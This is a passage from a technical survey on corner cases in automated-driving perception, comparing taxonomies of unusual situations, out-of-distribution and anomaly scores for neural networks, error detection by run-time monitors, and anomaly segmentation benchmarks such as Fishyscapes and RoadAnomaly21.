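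The levels have no obvious property in common. A leaf on the windscreen is not a relevant object on the road, joining a motorway adds no danger, and cyclists being overtaken are already in the network's training data. Some examples would also fit at another level. Breitenstein and colleagues list a trip from continental Europe to Great Britain, where everyone drives on the left, as a domain shift, but it could equally count as known objects in unusual places.

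The levels are still useful as a checklist. Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their examples much like instructions for people who record test data. Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, included the levels in a machine-readable vocabulary of 100 classes, which designers can use to generate scenarios for a driving simulator. Dead pixels and overexposure need additional scripts because they affect the camera rather than the simulated street. Researchers still describe corner cases in much the same way. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the part of the system that plans the car's path, describes a range from sensor and appearance shifts through unusual objects and rare scenes to dangerous interactions.

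### Radar, LiDAR and the network itself

Heidecker and colleagues extended the five levels, originally made for cameras, to LiDAR and radar and grouped them into layers. The sensor layer replaces the pixel level with a hardware level for defects and a physical level for outside influences. The content layer contains the domain, object and scene levels, and the temporal layer contains the scenario level.

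*One Ontology to Rule Them All* reproduces their table, which shows how much corner cases depend on the sensor. At the physical level, dirt on the lens disturbs a camera, interference disturbs a radar, and black cars can disappear from a LiDAR scan. A camera in good light would show the same black car clearly. At the object level, the LiDAR example is a dust cloud, which reflects laser pulses even though it isn't solid. At the scene level, the camera example is people pictured on a billboard, where no pedestrian could be.

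Heidecker and colleagues also added a method layer for cases that arise in the network. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* gives the example of a network that fails because its training data was incomplete. In *What Does Really Count?*, Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023) call these cases internal, as opposed to external cases that occur in the world, and give overlooked objects as an example. A pedestrian in ordinary clothes on a clear day is therefore a method-layer corner case if the network misses her. High uncertainty in the network, whether from the model or its data, can point to such cases.

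The method layer is separate from the sequence that runs from pixel to scenario. An unfamiliar cart that the network labels "person" belongs to both the object level and the method layer, but with a better network the same cart might no longer belong to the method layer. The same is true of the fog. The hidden child does not belong to the method layer as long as the network correctly segments what the camera shows.

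### Errors and rare combinations

The method layer resembles an older idea from software testing, where a corner case is an input that makes a program fail. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021) defines corner cases as inputs that lead to unexpected or incorrect behaviour of the AI function, and adds that they need not be rare.

Testers can search for such inputs automatically, even without labels. Houben and colleagues describe the *DeepTest* framework, which alters images in ways that should not affect the result. If a change in contrast changes the steering angle, the altered image is a corner case. *DeepXplore* gives the same image to three networks with different architectures and modifies it step by step to increase their disagreement, until they output different classes. *Corner case data description and detection* (2021) uses a related definition for classifiers,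 in which a corner case is an input that the network labels wrongly after a small perturbation, so even an image of an ordinary street can become one.

For a segmentation network with the 19 Cityscapes classes, the cart and the statue are corner cases under the error definition, because every class the network can output for them is wrong. The foggy street is a corner case if the fog causes errors. The hidden child is not, and neither is the wrong-way car if the network labels it "car". The wrong-way car can become a corner case if the "AI function" is instead a program that forecasts other drivers' paths and assumes they obey the rules.

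Taken literally, the error definition would make almost every image a corner case, because a single wrong pixel would be enough. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes and tested it on other images from the same dataset. They measured intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the prediction and the correct labels agree on a class, divided by the total area that either assigns to that class. The average over all classes was 80%, which is a good result but still leaves many pixels wrong.

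They therefore weight each error by its relevance. With $TP$ for the number of correctly labelled pixels of a class, and $FP(i)$ and $FN(i)$ marking pixels $i$ that the network wrongly includes or leaves out,

$$\text{IoU}_w = \frac{TP}{TP + \sum_i w(i)\,\big(FP(i)+FN(i)\big)}.$$

The weight $w(i)$ combines criteria such as how close an object is, how vulnerable its class is and how soon a collision could occur. Suppose a network gets 47 pixels of a class right and 53 wrong, for an ordinary IoU of 47%. If the errors are on a nearby person and weighted at 1.5, the weighted IoU falls to 37%. If they are on a distant bush and weighted at 0.5, it rises to 64%. The definition therefore includes relevance again, but as a matter of degree rather than the yes-or-no condition that Bolte and colleagues used. The calculation requires correct labels, so it works only on recorded data.

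Software testers also use "corner case" for a rare combination of individually normal parameter values. The wrong-way car fits this description well, since both the car and the lane are ordinary. The child and the van fit it too, though the combination is hardly rare on a residential street. The cart and the statue fit badly, because the list of parameters may have no entry for them.

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions a system is designed for. According to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, an ODD would by definition leave out many corner cases. Developers can derive some by combining permitted values for features such as weather and road type in unusual ways, but this doesn't produce cases that depend on a sequence of events.

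### Edge cases

Authors who separate edge cases from corner cases often follow Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition by Koopman and colleagues of an edge case as a rare situation that developers must specifically design for. "Rare" is relative to the size of the fleet. A situation that occurs once in a million kilometres may never happen to a particular driver, but a fleet that covers ten million kilometres a day would meet it about ten times daily. Koopman and colleagues use "corner case" for a coincidence of several normal conditions.

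Vater and colleagues, whom the same review quotes, define an edge case as lying at the boundary of one parameter and a corner case as resulting from a combination of several. Dense fog would then be an edge case because only visibility is extreme. Their account also covers things that are new but not rare, such as electric scooters when they first appeared on the streets.

This usage is far from universal. *A-Eye* (2022) describes corner cases as situations outside the normal operating parameters, which is almost the opposite of a combination of normal parameters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, finds that many authors use "corner case" and "edge case" as synonyms. It also cites the view that a corner case is an edge case only if its combination of conditions is both uncommon and novel. Rahmani and colleagues report the distinction drawn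 by Vater and colleagues, but review work under both names because other researchers use them interchangeably. They object to "anomaly" as a third synonym because they consider anomalies only a subset of edge cases.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflections of red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. Under the distinction by Vater and colleagues, this scene would be a corner case, since each element is normal on its own. Readers therefore have to check how each author defines the two terms, and sometimes no definition is given.

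### Improbable under the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, abandon lists of situations and start from the training data. Let $\tilde{x}$ be a new sensor reading, such as an image, $\tilde{y}$ its correct label and $P_D$ the distribution of the training data. The reading is a corner case if and only if

$$P_D(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}) \approx 0.$$

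They distinguish two main kinds, which correspond to semantic and covariate shift. A semantic corner case contains something new in an otherwise familiar image:

$$P_D(\tilde{y}) \approx 0,\qquad P_D(\tilde{x}_{\text{part}}) \approx 0,\qquad P_D(\tilde{x}_{\text{whole}}) > 0.$$

In a covariate corner case, the whole input looks unfamiliar, but the training labels still cover its content:

$$P_D(\tilde{x}) \approx 0,\qquad P_D(\tilde{y}) > 0.$$

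The cart is a semantic corner case because its label does not occur in the training data, the pixels that show it are unfamiliar, and the rest of the street looks normal. The foggy street is a covariate corner case. The statue is also a semantic corner case, because the formulas contain no term for relevance.

Whether the wrong-way car is a corner case depends on the network. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a familiar object in an unusual place acts like an unknown object if the network's output depends on location, and is not a corner case otherwise. The hidden child does not appear in $\tilde{x}$ and so cannot make $\tilde{x}$ improbable.

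The formulas don't work if taken literally, because an image can't be more probable than one of its parts. If a part has a probability near zero, the whole image must too. Schmidt and colleagues evidently mean that the image still resembles the training images in its overall appearance. They also want to include unfamiliar variants of known categories, but the formulas don't cover these, since an oddly shaped truck still has the label "truck", which is not improbable. And because no new image is an exact copy of a training image, the definition needs a cutoff for how much resemblance is enough. Their detector uses thresholds for this, with one branch for unknown objects and another for changes that affect the whole image.

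### The traffic jam and the hidden child

Schmidt and colleagues criticise example-based definitions for reflecting what people find difficult instead of what a network has learned. Their best example is the rush-hour traffic jam, which Breitenstein and colleagues list as a collective anomaly, meaning an unusual number of known objects. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which drive by themselves under limited conditions with a person ready to take over, operate only in traffic jams. An empty motorway would be the unfamiliar case for such a system.

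One could defend the examples on the grounds that "unusual" depends on the comparison, and a traffic jam is unusual for a network trained on flowing traffic. Breitenstein and colleagues make this kind of comparison elsewhere, for instance when they call a level crossing novel because the perception algorithm was not trained on one. The jam is therefore a fair objection to a fixed list that applies to every system, but a much weaker objection to the category of collective anomalies.

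Safety testing is also a good reason to want a fixed list. According to *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, manufacturers in Germany have to demonstrate the safety of highly automated vehicles with a catalogue of test scenarios. If corner cases were defined only by training data, the catalogue would have to differ for every manufacturer and change after every round of training, and an inspector would need access to the data. Schmidt and colleagues could answer that no catalogue will be complete, while a measure of probability also applies to situations nobody has thought of.

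Under the data-based definition, a situation stops being a corner case once similar examples are in the training set. Schmidt and colleagues present this as an advantage because it gives developers a way to resolve corner cases, by adding recordings or artificially imitating the expected disturbances. Koopman and colleagues similarly hold that an edge case stops being one once developers have identified and handled it. However, handling a situation is a stricter test than including it in the training data. A network may be trained on many foggy scenes and still miss pedestrians in fog. Fog would then still be a corner case under the error definition, but not under the data-based one.

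A child hidden behind a parked vehicle is the strongest counterexample to the data-based view. Children run out this way often enough that driving instructors warn about it, and a training set may contain many such events. Schmidt and colleagues reply that this is a known risk and that the difficulty is how the car behaves, not perception or missing data. They describe "observability" corner cases, in which the missing information has to come from earlier frames or from prior knowledge, such as the rule to drive slowly near parked cars. They leave the treatment of time to future work.

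This reply is convincing for a detector that works on single images, but it doesn't justify dropping the scene from the situations a car must handle. Breitenstein and colleagues created the category of risky scenarios for familiar situations that can end in a collision, and the van still blocks the view no matter how many training images are added. The data-based definition is therefore better suited to deciding what a detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag, and the examples to deciding what to test. The probability formula doesn't cover everything that endangers a car.

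*Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) defines a corner case as a highly relevant trajectory, or path of a road user over time, that is usually also very rare and anomalous. One example is a pedestrian who stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. A dataset may contain many kneeling pedestrians, but none in the middle of a road. Her trajectory is a corner case for anyone training a program to predict pedestrians' paths, but it matters for the safety of an automated car only if the car is close enough to be affected.

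The wrong-way car is a corner case under this definition if its path could conflict with that of the automated car. Recognising it requires knowing the lane's permitted direction as well as the car's trajectory. Rösch and colleagues give the similar example of a vehicle that runs a red light, whose path looks the same as one driven legally on green, so the violation can be recognised only from the traffic light. Breaking a rule can also be the right response to a corner case, as when an automated car has to cross a solid line to get past a parked ambulance.

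### From levels to generic problems

Schmidt and colleagues assign the pixel and domain levels to covariate corner cases and the object and scene levels to semantic ones, but leave parts of the scenario level unassigned. The table below differs from theirs at the scene level because a fallen tree or a crowd of demonstrators consists of things that have a class in the training labels, so there is no semantic shift under the generic definitions. The object level does not fully match the semantic category either, because Breitenstein and colleagues include a person on crutches there, who still belongs to the class "person".

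| Level | Generic problem that covers it |
|---|---|
| Pixel (hardware and physical levels in the extended version) | sensory anomaly detection |
| Domain | sensory anomaly detection; OOD detection only if covariate shift counts |
| Object | semantic anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and OOD detection, if the object has no class |
| Scene | none of the generic problems above; the wider literature treats contextual and collective anomalies separately |
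| Scenario, novel or anomalous | none for single images; anomaly detection if the input is a sequence with enough context |
| Scenario, risky | none, because the situation is familiar |
| Method layer | none as such; the closest is predicting whether a classifier's answer is wrong, which Hendrycks and Gimpel studied alongside OOD detection |

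## Generic scores for unfamiliar inputs

Driving researchers borrowed many anomaly scores, along with the definitions, from general machine learning. Some need only the outputs of a trained network. Others use its features, the numbers it computes just before its last layer (512 per image in a ResNet-18). The rest require additional networks or further training.

| Score or method | What it needs | Early test data |
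|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability, entropy | class probabilities | handwritten digits, small photographs, text, speech |
| Largest logit | logits | large photographs, street scenes |
| Energy | logits | small photographs, house numbers |
| Mahalanobis distance | features, labelled training data | small photographs, house numbers |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | features, stored features of the training data | small photographs, ImageNet |
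| Reconstruction error | a second network that learns to reproduce familiar inputs | speech, handwritten digits |
| Ensemble | several separately trained networks | standard classification and regression datasets, ImageNet |
| Outlier exposure | further training, example outliers | small photographs, house numbers, photographs of places, text |

Only the largest logit came with tests on street scenes from the beginning.

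### Scores from the outputs

The softmax score, $1-\max_k p_k$, uses only the largest probability. Entropy uses the probabilities of all $K$ classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has a probability of 100% and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, when all classes are equally likely. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a measure closely related to entropy and got results very similar to those from using the largest class probability.

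This example compares the output scores on three pixels, for a network whose only classes are car, truck and person. The first pixel lies on a van that could pass for a car or a truck, so the object is known but ambiguous. The second lies on a shopping cart, and the third on a sofa that the network confidently labels "car". In each score column, a higher number means a less familiar input.

| Pixel | Logits (car, truck, person) | $1-\max_k p_k$ | Entropy | Negative largest logit | Energy |
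|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van (known) | 8, 7.8, 0 | 0.45 | 0.69 | −8 | −8.6 |
| shopping cart (unknown) | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.26 | 0.75 | −2 | −2.3 |
| sofa (unknown) | 9, 1, 0 | 0.0005 | 0.004 | −9 | −9.0 |

The largest probabilities are 55% for the van, 74% for the cart and more than 99.9% for the sofa. The softmax score ranks the van, the only known object, as the strangest of the three because its probability is split between two classes with high logits. Entropy correctly ranks the cart as stranger than the van, but only by a small margin.

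The largest logit avoids this problem because logits do not have to add up to a fixed total. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed its negative as an anomaly score for networks with hundreds of classes. Many of these classes look alike, so a network may give every class a low probability for an ordinary image because its exact class is hard to determine. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, using the largest logit made almost no difference (AUROC 90.2% instead of 90.1%). For a network trained on the 365 kinds of scenes in Places365, it raised the average AUROC from 76% to 86%. Wang and colleagues list the largest logit as an open-set method, but this earlier paper proposed it for OOD detection.

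The largest logit also helps at the borders between objects, where segmentation networks are often unsure. Across the border from a car to the road beside it, the logit for "car" falls while the one for "road" rises. The largest softmax probability dips where they cross, but the largest logit can stay about the same. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this may be why the largest logit produced fewer false alarms along outlines than the largest softmax probability did.

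Energy combines all the logits:

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how it relates to the softmax score:

$$\ln \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k + E$$

For the van, this is 8 − 8.6 = −0.6, the logarithm of 55%. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an unfamiliar house number had almost the same top probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.2 and −7.1.

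For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six unfamiliar datasets, the reversed version of the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and AUROC on photographs of textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

Energy and the negative largest logit differ by at most $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. This limit is 2.9 for the 19 Cityscapes classes, and the two scores are nearly equal when one logit is much larger than the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute the success of both scores to the length of the feature vector, which tends to be greater for familiar images. The last layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, so longer feature vectors usually produce larger logits.

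Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the input, so that high energy means a rare input. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because the training loss depends only on the class probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit would lower the energy by 5 without changing the loss. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, but this has to be checked for each network.

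All four scores rank the sofa as the most familiar of the three objects. A real car could produce the same logits, and any score computed only from the logits would then be the same for both.

### Distances between features

The features may still differ, because the last layer condenses hundreds of numbers into one logit per class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure how far an input's features $h$ lie from those of the training data. They run the labelled training images through the finished network and compute the mean $\mu_c$ of the features for each class $c$. They also compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features typically spread around their class means. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

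$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. An input that deviates from the class mean by 3 in only the first feature scores 9, while one that deviates by 3 in only the second scores 1.

With CIFAR-10 as familiar data and house numbers as unfamiliar data, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 89.9% and the Mahalanobis distance 93.9%. Two refinements raised the Mahalanobis result to 99.1%. One alters each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, and the other adds up distances from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation examples. The method does not always scale well. Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and repeatedly got invalid numbers, because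 $\Sigma$ was too close to having no inverse.

The Mahalanobis distance treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test that rejected this assumption, and replaced the clouds with the training examples themselves. They scale every feature vector to length one and store those of the training set. The anomaly score of a new input is the distance to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

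$$\left\lVert \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert} - h_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

They used $k=50$ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The table shows their results on five unfamiliar datasets with an ordinarily trained network, again with the reversed FPR95.

| Score | Average FPR95 | Lowest and highest FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 57.7% | 45.2% to 66.5% | 90.9% |
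| Energy | 38.0% | 10.2% to 55.2% | 93.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 6.0% to 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 29.2% | 18.5% to 47.8% | 94.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance has both the best and the worst single result, so a test on one or two datasets could have made it look excellent or useless. Nearest-neighbour distance varies less across datasets, but it needs stored features and a fast way to search them. For segmentation, *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies nearest-neighbour distance to each location in an image.

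Training can matter more than the choice of score. When Sun and colleagues used a training method that pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance fell from 29% to 11%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares detection methods across 56 networks and finds that the particular pairing of network and method accounts for over 20% of the variance in performance, so a score that works best on one network may do poorly on another.

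Scaling the features to length one removes the property that Wang and colleagues credit for the energy score's success. This suggests that logit-based and distance-based scores might complement each other. Li and colleagues tested the sum of a softmax score and a Mahalanobis score. For some networks, the sum detected textures better, but it had no clear advantage on two other datasets.

### Reconstruction error and ensembles

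An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Engineers train it on ordinary images, without labels, and expect it to reconstruct unfamiliar content badly. The anomaly score of a pixel is $(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$, where $x_i$ is its value in the input and $\hat{x}_i$ is its value in the reconstruction.

In an early variant by Hendrycks and Gimpel, a small additional network uses the reconstruction to judge whether an input is normal. They trained it with artificially distorted examples. It raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97% for speech with background noise or in another language, and from 93% to almost 100% for handwritten digits.

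Street scenes proved much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a plain autoencoder on simulated streets with inserted objects and on real streets with motorcycles, bicycles and trains as the unknown classes. Its AUROCs were 66% and 64%, against 89% and 93% for the largest logit. They suspect that streets vary too much in layout and lighting for a method that works on factory products and brain scans.

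A model can reconstruct unfamiliar content well, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the content is familiar. Li and colleagues added noise to images of textures and had a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, restore them. The model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on these textures. In robot navigation, *InFeR* (2025) reports that reconstruction-based methods struggle to detect blocked paths where there are few visual features. For example, a bare wall is easy to reconstruct even when it blocks the robot's path.

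Ensembles use disagreement between networks as a sign of unfamiliarity. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposes training several networks separately for the same task. If $p^{(m)}$ are the probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar{p}$ is their average over $M$ networks, the entropy of the average has two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big) + I$$

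The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second, the mutual information $I$, measures how much they disagree. Suppose the van is ambiguous, and two networks each give it a 50% chance of being a car and a 50% chance of being a truck. The total entropy is 0.69, but $I$ is zero because the two predictions are the same. If one network gives the sofa a 99% chance of being a car and the other gives it a 99% chance of being a truck, the total is again 0.69, but 0.64 of it comes from disagreement. An ensemble can therefore flag the sofa as unfamiliar, provided that its members do not all make the same mistake.

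An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one. An alternative that needs less computation runs a single network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. In the street tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, this method reached an AUROC of 91% on the real images but only 70% on the simulated ones.

### Training with example outliers

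Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, change the network itself. They continue its training with two kinds of images, familiar ones $x$ with labels $y$ and example outliers $x'$ without labels, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k(x')\Big].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, and the constant $\lambda$ (0.5 in the image experiments) sets its weight. For the sofa's logits, the second term is 5.7, while equal logits would reduce it to 1.1. Training on sofas or similar objects would therefore make the network less confident in its wrong prediction.

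The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from a large collection of small web images, after removal of all images that also occur in CIFAR-10. FPR95, here not reversed, fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For Places365, with outliers from ImageNet, it fell from 63.5% to 28.2%. The outliers did not have to look much like the later test images. A network for house numbers trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could also detect emojis. Images distorted with noise were useless as outliers because the network memorised the noise pattern.

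Equal probabilities do not guarantee high energy. Logits of 9, 9 and 9 would satisfy the second term perfectly, but their energy is −10.1, which makes the input look even more familiar than the sofa did. Liu and colleagues use a training loss that penalises familiar images with energy above one limit and outliers with energy below another. On CIFAR-10, the reversed FPR95 was 3.3% with this loss and 8.5% with the original form of outlier exposure.

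*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution to this energy training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from the example outliers. Such a classifier is not trained to flag an object that resembles neither the training data nor those outliers. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that outlier exposure loses its advantage when the outliers are unlike the real unknowns.

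Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave a network an explicit class for unknown objects. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of unknown objects were cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They also found that outlier exposure can make a network less robust. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way lost more than ten points of accuracy on altered images of its known classes. A driving network trained this way could detect shopping carts better but make more mistakes in fog.

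### The wrong-question argument

Li and colleagues think better formulas cannot fix these scores, because they measure uncertainty or feature distance rather than whether an input comes from the training distribution. Training a network only to separate its known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

One experiment demonstrates the problem with distance-based scores on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of the test images correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, since nothing in training had required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

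In a test of logit-based scores, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Scores based on uncertainty can also make the opposite error and flag familiar images as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network's predictions for them are rightly uncertain. These scores separated such familiar images from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

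Failures are easier to find in networks with two or three classes, because a network with many classes has to learn more varied features. Li and colleagues therefore also tested 14 larger networks trained or adapted for ImageNet. When the softmax score's threshold was set to keep 95% of the familiar images, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images across three datasets were also accepted. Larger networks did better. On the dataset of new ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the images, while the largest network, which had trained on internet-scale data, accepted 56%.

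To find out where the errors come from, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not do this, because nobody has examples of the unknown objects in advance. Even this classifier made errors, which they call irreducible on the grounds that the features of some familiar and unfamiliar images are indistinguishable. The test shows only that no linear boundary separates them. Irrelevant features caused another part of the error. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

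Two results support this analysis for data other than ordinary photographs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examined signals that a network produces when parts of it are switched off. In 19 tests, a classifier trained with labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting material properties, shows both kinds of failure. In two of its five tasks, the detectors missed information that the features contained, while in the other three, even a classifier trained to find the unfamiliar materials did no better than chance on average.

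Balachandran also found that a flawed test can make a detector look worse than it is. One detector had an AUROC of 33% on scanned documents, far worse than guessing, because the training data included memos, the class that was supposed to be unknown. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 91%.

Li and colleagues extend their argument to ensembles and to models of probability density. With more training data, the members of an ensemble become more certain about their parameters and disagree less. With unlimited data, the disagreement would disappear, although unknown objects would still exist. Density has a different problem. By Bayes' rule,

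$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) \propto \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of the training data. A model of the training data provides only the denominator. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is would rate every dog as 100 times less probable than any cat, though both are familiar.

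An experiment with the Mahalanobis distance supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The model then described the training features less accurately but detected new classes better.

### Looking for errors instead

The best reply is that a car does not need to know which distribution an image comes from, only whether its network can handle the image. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made this case before Li and colleagues published their critique. They argue that engineers should judge a run-time monitor, a component that watches a network during use, by its ability to discard wrong predictions. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) writes the goal as a formula. If $f(x)$ is the network's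 prediction and $\Omega(x)$ the correct label, the monitor should raise an alarm exactly when

$$f(x) \neq \Omega(x).$$

By this standard, a score that measures uncertainty is acceptable if the network is more uncertain when it is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this is often the case. Their softmax score separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100.

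The new standard also changes which scores look good. In the three-pixel example, the softmax score ranks the van as the strangest object. If the softmax probabilities are accurate, the network mislabels such pixels 45% of the time, so an alarm would often be justified. The largest logit and energy no longer rank the van as strangest, which corrects the ranking for OOD detection but makes this likely error harder to find. The same holds for the ImageNet photographs with several objects. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise reports that methods optimised for OOD detection are generally worse at detecting a network's own failures.

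Conversely, a very good OOD detector may raise unnecessary alarms. In the speech experiment, the distortions raised the network's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. The reconstruction-based detector nevertheless detected the distorted recordings almost perfectly, which Hendrycks and Gimpel counted as a success. A monitor that rejected all of these recordings would have discarded correct predictions for about 70% of them.

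The reply does not hold when an object belongs to none of the network's classes. Any label for the sofa is wrong, so a monitor should flag it under either standard, yet the output scores rate it as more familiar than the van. Confidently labeling the dogs as trucks is also an error. The experiments by Li and colleagues with new classes are therefore equally strong evidence against using the scores to detect errors, but their experiments with ambiguous familiar images are much weaker evidence.

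Some evidence links unfamiliar inputs to errors. In *MOOD*, detectors tended to do better where the network's errors were much larger on unfamiliar materials than on familiar ones. But Guérin and colleagues found that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that OOD tests do not identify the best monitor for errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-based aircraft landing, likewise describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

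*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes assessing both problems together, and criticises an earlier method that combines several scores to handle both but is still tested on each separately. In a joint test, a detector would have to flag the sofa in every case and the van when the network mislabels it. The softmax score can flag the mislabelled van but not the sofa. Replacing it with the largest logit or energy makes the detector less able to flag the mislabelled van and still unable to flag the sofa.

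## Unknown objects in camera images

An automated car must locate unfamiliar objects as well as detect them. Anomaly segmentation therefore gives every pixel an anomaly score. This branch of the field has produced more methods and benchmarks designed for driving than any other.

The generic scores are easy to compute for each pixel, but they work poorly on roads. In 2019, Blum and colleagues applied several of them to a segmentation network and found none accurate enough for safety-critical use. Shoeb and colleagues later compared methods on RoadObstacle21, a newer set of images with objects lying on the road. The softmax score had an average precision of 15.7% and an ensemble had 1.1%, while the best methods exceeded 90%.

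### What each dataset counts as an anomaly

Most of these datasets treat the 19 Cityscapes classes as the known classes. They differ in where the unknown objects come from and in how much of each image is evaluated.

Lost and Found (2016) shows small obstacles on German streets and in car parks, filmed with the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. Its annotators outlined the obstacles and, roughly, the road, and left everything else unlabelled. They also marked children and bicycles as hazards, although Cityscapes has classes for both, so a network that correctly labels a child "person" is counted as missing an anomaly. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) removed those images and some with faulty labels, leaving 1,043 of the 1,203 test images. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) notes that the dataset's makers presented it as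 a collection of small obstacles. It also suits anomaly segmentation because its test set contains objects that are missing from the training set.

Fishyscapes has three parts. For Static, Blum and colleagues pasted twelve kinds of objects, including cows, sofas and aeroplanes, into Cityscapes images at random sizes and positions. They added artificial fog to some images so that nobody could find the pasted objects by comparing them with the originals. Web works the same way but takes new objects from the internet every three months. For the third part, they relabelled images from Lost and Found so that buildings and trees are also evaluated, and dropped the children and bicycles. The objects in these images are real, so this part can reveal when a method has only learned to recognise pasting.

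Hendrycks and colleagues tested the largest logit on two datasets, StreetHazards (simulated streets with inserted objects) and BDD-Anomaly (real streets). The unknown classes in BDD-Anomaly are motorcycles, bicycles and trains. These are all Cityscapes classes, so researchers have to train a separate network without them.

RoadAnomaly (2019) contains 60 images from the internet with animals, rocks and debris on or near roads. Chan and colleagues removed the poor images, added 68 new ones and published the result as RoadAnomaly21. They labelled everything that clearly fits no Cityscapes class as an anomaly, wherever it appears in the image. They excluded doubtful cases, street lights and background features such as mountains and water. For RoadObstacle21, they mostly took their own photographs of objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Switzerland and Germany. Some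 show the road at night or in snow. The labels of both test sets are secret, so researchers submit their results to a server for scoring.

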